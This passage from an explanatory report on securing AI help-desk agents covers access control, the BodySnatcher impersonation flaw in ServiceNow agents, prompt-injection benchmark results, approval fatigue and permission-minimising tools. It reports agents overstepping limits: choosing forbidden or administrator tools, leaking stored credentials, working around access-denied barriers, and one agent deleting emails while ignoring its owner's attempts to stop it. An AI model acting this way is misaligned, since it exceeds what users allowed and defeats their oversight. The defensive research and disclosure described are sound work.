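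Checking records one at a time can also misjudge whether a user should see a summary. A dozen harmless tickets about returned laptops might together reveal that a company is closing a department. A count of open tickets in each department, however, may reveal nothing sensitive even if few employees can read the tickets themselves. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should judge the sensitivity of data an agent has aggregated, and whether users are authorised to see the result. They also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, which is the main difficulty with the task limit.

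These drawbacks are easier to justify when an outsider will see the output. A company could reasonably apply the full rule to replies and ticket fields that customers can read, and relax the check on recipients for summaries that only one employee will see.

### BodySnatcher: running agents as somebody else

All these limits depend on the service knowing who is using the agent. Costello found a flaw, nicknamed BodySnatcher, in ServiceNow that let someone without an account pose as any user whose email address they knew. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

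ServiceNow lets companies connect its chatbot to outside programs such as Slack, so that employees can ask for help without signing in to ServiceNow. The outside program proves its own identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then works out which employee is writing. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it made two mistakes, which AppOmni describes:

- It shipped these connections with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned the secret could use it against any ServiceNow system where they were active.
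- It matched the person writing to an account by email address alone, without asking for a second proof of identity.

By Costello's account, these mistakes would have done little harm on their own, because an outsider could send messages in an administrator's name but could not see the replies. The agents made the flaw critical, since the same route could start any active agent that the impersonated user was allowed to run, including agents the company had never made available in a chat channel.

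One of them was the record-management agent from the ticket test, which ServiceNow had supplied to every customer that installed its agent software. Costello, acting as an outsider, used it to create an account and give that account the administrator role. The agent required confirmation before each change, and Costello supplied it while still posing as the administrator.

Kolhe groups BodySnatcher with attacks in which an agent sends data to people who should not see it, but describes the flaw as a failure to check who was asking. The intersection rule would have offered only limited protection, because ServiceNow would have treated the attacker as the administrator when it worked out the user, the task and the recipients. Only the agent's own permissions could then have limited the attack, and this agent could create records in any table, including the one that assigns roles. ServiceNow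 classifies the flaw in the MITRE catalogue as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the agent better than it fits the failed identity check.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts and provided updates for customers who run the software themselves. It disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026. The fix replaced the shared secret and removed the record-management agent. Customers who host their own systems need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API, the component that accepts outside messages.

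AppOmni cautions that customers can still build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever ServiceNow links an outside user to an account, reviewing agents before anyone deploys them, and checking regularly for agents that nobody uses. An unused agent is a risk if it remains active, because BodySnatcher did not depend on where the company had deployed the agent.

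There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. ServiceNow told customers it had seen none before the October patch, according to CyberScoop. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 January 2026 and attached to the MITRE entry, also lists none. However, an attack would have been easy to miss because the attacker's actions would appear under a real administrator's account. Customers can look for administrators they do not recognise, but that would not reveal an attacker who only read records.

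### Official guidance on agent identity

NIST has published the most detailed official work on agent identity in 2026, but it has not yet produced final guidance. In its February concept paper, NIST mostly asked questions, including how agents should prove their authority and how to handle delegation. The paper drew about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of project. Opinion was divided on whether to adapt or replace existing identity standards, with more support for adapting them.

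The August post advised organisations to stop sharing people's credentials with agents and to narrow permissions as one party delegates work to another. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for each agent to have a distinct identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent's actions should go into a log that it cannot alter, and the model that decides what the agent tries to do should not also set the agent's permissions.

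Under the principles, identity is only part of the defense against attacks like Costello's. Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and deterministic access decisions. Deterministic decisions follow fixed rules, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer, however persuasive the text in the ticket.

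Access controls are harder to apply when agents recruit other agents, particularly when the agents belong to different services. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the access-control company Permit.io, discusses a warning from the US National Security Agency about hidden chains of delegation. If one agent calls another, which then calls a database, the database may receive only the last agent's credential. It cannot enforce limits that the original user set unless every step passes them on. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is meant to carry this information along the chain and help narrow the permissions at each step. In Costello's test, passing on the administrator's identity would have changed nothing, because the agents already had it. The chain would also have needed to carry the limits of the original task.

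NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. Until the guide appears, companies have official principles but no official example of a working system to copy. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), lists a summary of the comments and a resource hub as available, and the centre is still taking feedback. (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".)

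## Relying on the model's judgement or a person's approval

ServiceNow's permissions allowed every step of the two-ticket test, so only the model or the administrator could still have stopped the copying. The model could have declined to follow the ticket, or the administrator could have refused the call that changed the ticket. Either would have had to recognise a bad action when it came up, and researchers have begun to measure how often models and people fail to do so.

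### Telling the model which tools it may use

A developer can list the permitted tools in an agent's standing instructions and forbid the rest. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested whether models obey such a list. Uppala assembled 507 tool descriptions for real services, such as the payment company Stripe, and labelled each with a subject like payments or analytics. In each of 200 tasks, an agent meant for one subject received a request that best fitted a tool from another. Some requests named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some included a false claim of senior rank, and some began with a harmless step that led up to it.

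Three models attempted every task under three conditions. With no guidance, a model was given the tools for both subjects and no instruction about which it could use. With an allowlist, it received the same tools and an instruction that listed the permitted ones and forbade all others. In the third condition, a program between the agent and its tools removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

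| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the abstract, Uppala says the 48–68% rates occurred even when models had explicit instructions not to use the tools. But the models had no such instructions in that condition, so the figures show how often they chose forbidden tools without being told not to, rather than how often they disobey instructions. The same applies to Claude Haiku 4.5's 96% rate on tasks with a false claim of rank. In one of these tasks, a user who claimed to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and the model chose the payments tool. With the allowlist, its rate on these tasks fell to 22%.

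The allowlist column best measures whether a model follows instructions, and its results are hard to predict. Of the models tested, Qwen chose forbidden tools least often without guidance and most often with it. A company that switches models could therefore weaken its access control even if its instructions stay the same.

Uppala also required the models to call a tool, so they could not refuse or ask a question. In a separate run without that requirement, Uppala gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the allowlist, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Claude's 11.5% rate of breaking the rule would therefore probably be lower in a product that lets it decline. All three models are also small, and stronger ones may do better.

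The 0% for hidden tools follows from the design. Uppala counts how often a model picks a forbidden tool from its list, and the list contains none, so even a model that picked forbidden tools at every opportunity would score 0%. If a model names a hidden tool anyway, the program refuses the call. This guarantee is more useful than a low measured rate, but it depends on correct labels and rules, and it does not cover harmful use of the remaining tools. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant leaked the tokens with a tool it was supposed to have.

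### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

Agents also overreach when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three had narrow permissions, and three had broader ones, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a validation step. Each narrow tool returned a temporary error on its first use and worked on the next. The researchers counted a failure if an agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one.

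Six of the eleven models failed on more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did worst at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors were a major trigger for these failures. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. In one example, an agent enrolling a student was told the service was briefly unavailable. It switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although a retry would have worked.

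The count is strict, since an agent fails even if it tries two narrow tools before a broad one. A human engineer might do the same under pressure. The pattern is still a concern for a help desk, because an ordinary outage could lead its agents to use the most powerful tools they have.

General safety training did little to prevent this. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method for training agents to refuse harmful requests to two models. A Mistral model's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its failure rate on the tool tasks only fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. A Qwen model also became much less harmful, yet its failure rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. These results are less surprising given that none of the tool tasks involves a harmful request. The user asks for something ordinary, and the tasks test how much access the agent uses to do it.

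Instructions to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating reduced the failures, but the effect weakened once tools started returning errors. Training models on worked examples, then rewarding them for finishing tasks with narrow tools, worked better. It cut Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. However, the training used the same pattern of errors as the test, in which a second try always succeeds. Some of the gain may disappear with real services, where a second try can also fail.

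### Whether agents protect credentials

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) of the identity company Okta tried to get stored credentials out of agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that people control through messaging apps. The results varied widely across the underlying models they tried. Some agents refused, and one became so cautious that it would not explain how a token was stored, which was public information. Another, running on a model without the usual safeguards, was asked only to fill in a web form, but it put its entire store of credentials in the email field.

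One agent handed over a token for a test email account, then immediately warned that this was a security risk and that the user should revoke the token. The model could evidently identify the risk, but it did so only after disclosing the token.

In another test, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's messaging account. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed to a series of requests that each seemed cautious or harmless. Partway through, the researchers reset the agent, which removed the earlier requests from its input, and it later sent them the token. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk describes this kind of manipulation as "long and slow" work, which suggests that the models' training provides some resistance. Kirk and Daly give no success rates, so their tests show only that such leaks can happen. Their main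 advice is to limit what the agent can reach.

### How often prompt injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to trick models, and it turns the attacks that work on many models into a benchmark. The 2026 version has about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with up to 15. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other companies' models that Anthropic lists had rates between 24% and 53%.

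These rates are much lower than a year earlier. In November 2025, a single strong attack against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attacks have changed since then, so the figures show the direction of change but not its exact size.

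Changing the attacks in a test can affect the result as much as changing the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. By September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. The benchmark had added new scenarios and attacks, and the test now included an older model that answers some requests in place of Opus 5.

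Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts also varied by type of task. It was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for general tool use. Help desk agents mostly do general tool use, so the 0.0% rate is the most encouraging result available for them.

### Attackers who adapt

Citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic warns that a model can withstand a benchmark's known attacks and still fall for new ones. It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against new models, making 200 attempts at each scenario.

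Anthropic ran these tests with and without injection classifiers, which it calls "probes". They check the result of a tool call before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The table shows how often Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1.

| Attacker | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of Shade | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
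| Stronger version, with longer and more varied training | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |

The probes blocked more than three quarters of each attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But a persistent attacker needs only one success, and the stronger version of Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

All the stronger attacker's successes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate filter detects material related to hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This suggests Fable 5.1 is far more robust than the table implies. But customers get both models, and the older one handled about 64% of the requests in this test.

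Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed, so it is reasonable not to read 56.87% as a forecast. But an attacker who knows which help desk product a company uses could buy the same product and practise on it without the company noticing.

Anthropic also offers "auto mode", which adds another classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 web-browsing scenarios, compared with 2.64% of attempts with all safeguards off. The attacks were developed against an older model, so the test does not show how well auto mode would stop an attacker who had practised against it.

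### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose that a hostile ticket has a 1% chance of success and that attackers send a company 1,000 of them. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one reveals nothing about the others, then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

The company should expect about ten successes. At 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt on the benchmark, the chance of at least one success is still about 63%.

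Real attempts are not independent, because some setups are much easier to attack than others and attempts against a hard one tend to fail together. With a 4.7% chance each time, 100 independent attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 would have succeeded at least once about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Similarly, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, yet nine scenarios resisted all 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would be extraordinarily unlikely for even one scenario to do so.

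This helps a company whose setup is hard to attack, but it doesn't reduce the total harm. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a certain message always works on the agents at 1% of companies and never works on the rest. An attacker who sends it 1,000 times to one company has only a 1% chance of success, but one who sends it once to each of 1,000 companies can expect ten successes.

The success rate may also change over repeated attempts. An attacker who can see the agent's replies learns from each failure and can reuse a message that works, but a company that spots the attempts can block the sender.

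### Asking a person to approve each call

With per-call approval, the program pauses after the model proposes a tool call and runs it only if a person agrees. Some products call this supervised execution. Per-call approval could have stopped both the Supabase and ServiceNow attacks if the person had read and understood the request.

A person approving an agent's action needs to know more than the name of the tool. In the ServiceNow test, an approval prompt for updating INC0000002 would have looked routine because the administrator had asked the agent to work on that ticket. To see the problem, the administrator would have needed to know what the new text said, that it came from another ticket, and which outsider could read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action.

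Approval prompts often leave out what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like an ordinary installation step, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Several calls that each look acceptable can also add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore describes an approval screen that links the proposed call to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

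### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts start approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. The best available measurement comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which agents proposed some actions that went beyond the user's task. Participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%).

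Letting people write their own rules in advance did not help. In the experiment's first sample, participants with their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain (95% confidence interval: about 10 to 40 points).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not explain what the action would do. Some reports involved both. These numbers don't measure how often approval works, because people don't file reports about accidents that a prompt prevented.

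The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate. Fixed rules first block the most dangerous actions, other rules approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can reverse it. A help desk might approve searches automatically, ask a person to review replies to customers, and always block the agent from changing administrator roles.

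*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists other ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. A program can group related actions into one decision, ask the user to approve a whole plan, or interrupt only when an action would leave a sandbox, a restricted area where mistakes do limited damage. The user approves a plan before the agent reads the ticket, so plan approval protects against a hostile ticket only if ordinary software then stops the agent from departing from the plan.

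Standing approvals are even riskier. In one of Okta's tests, the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some items in the computer's password store. An agent later retrieved a Wi-Fi password from the store and sent it to an attacker without triggering a new approval prompt.

A person's refusal of one call may not prevent the outcome either, because the agent can try another way to achieve it. OpenAI tested what models do after they meet a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. To reliably prevent the outcome, the program also has to block other calls that would achieve it.

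Some companies now use a second model for part of the reviewing. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a feature called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it judges unsafe. A model does not get tired, but it can misjudge a command, and an attacker may be able to write text that misleads both models.

### Keeping the confirmation outside the conversation

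A developer can also instruct the agent to ask for approval before it does anything serious. The agent decides when to ask, so this safeguard is only as reliable as the model. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes a case from February 2026 in which an OpenClaw agent began planning to delete large numbers of its owner's emails. The owner had told it to confirm destructive actions first, but the agent had lost track of that instruction, and it ignored attempts to stop it from a phone.

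OpenAI measured the effect of such instructions in simulated workplaces designed to make mistakes likely. A policy telling the model when to seek approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

Bishop Fox, a security testing company, recommends keeping the confirmation separate from the agent's conversation, because an agent that controls the confirmation prompt can confirm its own actions. If the program accepts a "yes" in the chat as approval, a hostile ticket can claim that the manager has already agreed. An injected instruction can also make the model describe a leak as routine maintenance if the model writes the description that the reviewer sees.

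It is safer for ordinary software to handle approvals. The program decides which calls need approval, builds the approval prompt from the call's actual inputs, and accepts an answer only through a separate screen that the agent cannot operate. It should also tie the approval to those exact inputs, so that the agent cannot change the recipient afterwards. It also needs to verify who is answering, or an impostor can confirm the agent's actions, as in the BodySnatcher attack.

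### What these checks add to permissions

Permissions cannot block every harmful action, because some actions are harmful only in context. For example, the agent that emails weekly summaries could send one client's details to another without exceeding its permissions, but the model or an employee reviewing the email might notice the mistake.

Both checks are also easy to add, because a company can switch on an injection classifier or an approval prompt without reorganising its database or correcting years of inaccurate permissions. They can reinforce each other too. If 1% of hostile tickets get past the model and a reviewer approves 40% of the resulting calls, about 0.4% of the tickets succeed. That calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks fail independently, but a well-written ticket may both mislead the model and make the call look normal to the reviewer.

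Reviewers are most useful when they see only a few requests, each for an action that matters, such as emailing a customer, issuing a refund or deleting data. Relying on the model's judgement or a reviewer's approval is not a good way to protect stored tokens, because failing to block a single read exposes the token, and an agent that summarises tickets never needs to read one.

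## Limiting the tools and records an agent can reach

A company can keep an agent away from stored tokens by giving it no tool or permission that reaches them. Ordinary software can refuse an agent's requests in three places: the list of tools shown to the model, the code that runs each tool, and the data store that holds the records. Each stops requests that the others let through.

### Where software can refuse a request

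If an agent has no refund tool, no ticket can make it issue a refund. That is why hiding the forbidden tools worked so well in Uppala's test. But limiting which tools a model can call doesn't limit the arguments it passes to them. If a `get_ticket` tool takes a ticket number, the model can supply any number.

The list helps even less when a tool is broad. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of `manage_github`, a tool that accepts any request to GitHub. An agent that needs it to propose a code change can also use it to delete branches. Supabase's `execute_sql` is just as broad.

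The tool's own code runs after the model has filled in the inputs, so it can check a ticket number, recipient or amount against a rule. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such checks in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two open-source frameworks for building agents, and in a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call against a policy by default. A framework may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would also pass that check.

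Mellafe Zuvic built a mock shop and gave LangChain a fixed call to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it. Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the attacker's account was not on the shop's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also refuses unlisted tools and payments above a ceiling, and it refuses the call if any error occurs. The operator sets the lists and ceilings, and no model output can change them.

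ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An earlier version had allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the check against the payment limit failed to catch. Mellafe Zuvic then had a model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why each attempt failed. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced. In a separate test it allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to estimate how often it would block legitimate calls in real use.

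These checks matter most for companies that use cheaper models. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the flagship models.

The database applies its access rules to every query, whichever program sends it, so it can still protect records if a developer forgets a check in one tool or adds a second tool that reaches the same table. But a database normally receives only a query and a role. It cannot limit the agent to one customer's ticket unless the tool's code also identifies the ticket the agent is handling.

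Agents that operate a web browser are harder to limit because their tools are clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish one ticket from another. Christodorescu and colleagues cite ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce.

### Counting what one ticket can reach

A hypothetical help desk keeps 10,000 tickets and 40 tokens in one Postgres database. An attacker opens a ticket containing instructions for the agent, and the model follows them. The table compares three sets of tools the agent might have.

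| | Any SQL, using a role that can read and write every table | `get_ticket(number)` and `reply(number, text)` | `get_ticket()` and `reply(text)`, bound to the current ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets the agent can read | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Stored tokens it can read | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Tickets it can reply to | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Tickets and tokens it can delete | 10,040 | 0 | 0 |

The first design exposes 10,040 records, while the last exposes only one, which the attacker wrote. The second and third designs offer the model the same two tools, so checking the tool list would not distinguish them. In the third design, however, the server records which ticket the agent is handling, and the model never supplies a ticket number. The count of zero exposed tokens for the second design is optimistic, because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into their tickets.

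A short set of rules in Postgres can enforce the third design:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON tickets TO helpdesk_agent;
GRANT INSERT ON replies TO helpdesk_agent;

ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE replies ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_current ON tickets
  FOR SELECT TO helpdesk_agent
  USING (id = current_setting('app.ticket_id')::int);

CREATE POLICY reply_current ON replies
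  FOR INSERT TO helpdesk_agent
  WITH CHECK (ticket_id = current_setting('app.ticket_id')::int);
```

The first policy lets the agent's role read a ticket only if its number matches `app.ticket_id`, which the server sets at the start of each transaction. The second applies the same test to new replies. The role has no permission on the tokens table, so that table needs no policy. If the server doesn't set the number, the query fails instead of returning every ticket.

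These rules support the narrow tools but can't replace them, because Postgres lets any role change a setting like `app.ticket_id`. An agent that could run its own SQL could switch to another ticket and read it. The agent's role also must not own the tables or be exempt from row-level security, as service_role was in the Supabase demonstration. Staff need their own policies, because turning on row-level security hides every row from ordinary roles that have none.

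The binding also fails if the agent works through many tickets in one conversation. By the time it reaches the attacker's ticket, the model's input contains other customers' tickets, and the model can copy them into a reply that the database allows. The program should clear the model's input before each ticket. `get_ticket` should also leave out the staff's internal notes, since the model could copy them into its reply to the customer.

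### The WorkOS incident

Narrow tools offer no protection if outsiders can query the service behind them directly. WorkOS, which sells sign-in and access-control software to other companies, discovered on 30 October 2026 that someone had copied records from one of its internal tools. Its sales staff looked up accounts with the tool, which combined data from the company's customer database, support system and messaging.

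According to WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the records included contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions. WorkOS found no evidence that the intruder had reached the data in its own products. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published four days later, attributes the incident to four gaps:

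- The tool's programming interface was open to the internet.
- It accepted a predictable credential that WorkOS had intended only for local development.
- It did not limit how quickly a caller could request records.
- WorkOS's monitoring missed the first access on 25 October. An employee noticed unusual activity five days later, after the bulk copying had ended.

The caller was a security researcher's AI agent. The researcher told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared. The server accepted the agent's requests, so the agent did not need to trick a model. If WorkOS's own agent had used this tool, even a perfect tool list would not have protected the records.

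The gaps WorkOS lists don't include a lack of checks on individual records. Such checks would have been difficult to apply because a shared development credential doesn't identify which employee's access the server should look up. If each employee had signed in separately and could open only the accounts they handled, one guessed credential would probably have exposed far fewer records.

ServiceNow had a similar problem earlier in the year. TechRadar's *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* reports that attackers queried tables in customers' systems through an interface that did not require a login. ServiceNow restricted the interface to signed-in users on 5 June 2026. The company did not say what data the attackers reached, but ServiceNow systems usually hold support tickets.

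### Roles, attributes and relationships

Once a service knows who is asking, it needs rules about what they may do. Most systems use one or more of three kinds.

Role-based access control gives the same permissions to everyone with a given role. In tianpan.co's example, agents of the type "code-generation" can never delete production databases. Roles are easy to review because there are few of them, but they limit access to tickets only coarsely, since a "support agent" role that may read tickets usually covers all 10,000.

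Attribute-based access control also considers facts about the request, such as the time, the task or the record's status. The same blog describes a rule that lets one agent read files in one folder, for one task and for only eight minutes. The blog recommends using roles for fixed limits and attributes for limits that change with the task. The row-level policies above are attribute rules because they compare a ticket's number with a fact about the current request.

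Relationship-based access control decides who can access a record from the recorded relationships between people and records. In an example from Zuplo, an API management company, the system decides whether Alice may view a document by following the recorded links from her to the document or its folder. Google described this model in its paper on Zanzibar, the system behind permissions in Drive and YouTube. A help desk could use it to let an agent read only the tickets of the customer it is serving. In a live demonstration summarised in Conffab's *Are Your AI Agents Secure?*, a support agent that served several companies leaked one company's tickets to another until the presenter turned such checks on.

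Relationship-based permissions can also give an agent too much access. OpenFGA, an open-source program based on Google's model, lets a company make a reporting agent a member of the whole organisation, so the agent can read every project and issue. That access may suit a reporting agent, but if the agent reads a hostile ticket, the attacker gains the same access.

### Permissions that end with the task

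All three kinds of rule can leave an agent with permissions it isn't using. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* describes a pattern in which an agent starts with no permissions and receives only what its current task needs. For the invented help desk, it would work like this:

1. An employee asks the agent to answer ticket 7,412. The application creates a task and links it to that agent.
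2. The application stores a grant that lets the task read and reply to ticket 7,412.
3. Before each tool call, the application asks OpenFGA whether the task has the required grant and whether the calling agent is the one linked to the task. It separately checks that the employee has access to the ticket.
4. When the task ends, the application deletes the grants.

A grant can also expire after a set time, such as ten minutes, or allow only a set number of calls. Expiry is a backup in case the application crashes before it deletes the grants. If the agent passes work to another agent, the application can create a new task with fewer permissions for the second agent. Auth0, which sells a hosted service of this kind, adds that an agent working for one user must not be able to use a task that another user created.

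Deleting old permissions matters even if the application checks every call correctly. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes correct decisions on individual calls from least privilege over the whole time an agent operates. An agent that still has last week's permission to read a ticket will pass today's check, even though it no longer needs to read that ticket. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* similarly recommends temporary credentials that expire automatically.

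An employee can easily undermine this pattern by clicking "always allow" to avoid repeated prompts. OpenFGA supports this option, which gives a permission to all of an agent's tasks, across sessions, and so recreates a standing permission. OpenFGA also only stores and checks grants, so the application still has to decide which grants a task needs, which OpenFGA describes as an active area of research.

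### Calculating the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates that decision for services that use OAuth scopes. The agent first turns the user's request into a list of planned tool calls. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call, calculates the least permissive combination that covers them all, and asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. It then checks each call against the approved scopes and adds the user's real credentials only to calls that pass, so the agent never holds them.

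The calculation is necessary because several scopes may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. MiniScope chooses the scopes that minimise

total cost = sum of cost(*s*) over every chosen scope *s*

on the condition that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows, so MiniScope avoids a broad scope when narrower ones will do.

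Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models chose the same minimum set as MiniScope in 70–83% of cases, and open models did so in 20–34%. MiniScope made the agent only 1–6% slower. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

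They also applied the method to the connectors in ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more permissions than their features needed. For instance, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features that needed 32 methods, but it requested permissions covering 50, including ones that change and delete emails. The companies may have changed these connectors since December 2025.

These tests measure how small the permissions are, not how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks the agent completes. MiniScope guarantees that no call runs outside the permissions the user has granted. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. Refusing prevents the deletion but also stops the reply, and a user who approves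 without reading the request gets no protection.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables for Google's services and for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data. For 29.8–33.3% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient, and each allowed something the other did not. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these percentages don't measure how often real agents face this choice.

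One of Xu's examples is reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods across 10 services, including some that write data. The alternative, `cloud-platform.read-only`, allows 565 methods across 27 services but grants only read access. `bigquery` scores better under MiniScope's cost formula because it allows fewer methods, but a company more concerned about damage than disclosure would prefer the read-only scope. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission, which is sensible but makes the approval prompt longer.

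### Hiding risky tools until they are needed

MiniScope sets permissions for a whole plan. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, June 2026) introduced risk-aware causal gating, which changes the tool list at every step. A developer first describes what each tool requires and produces, how risky it is, and which facts a trusted step must establish before the agent may use it. A program then finds a route from the current state to the user's goal and shows the model only the next tools on that route. It hides a risky tool until the required facts are established.

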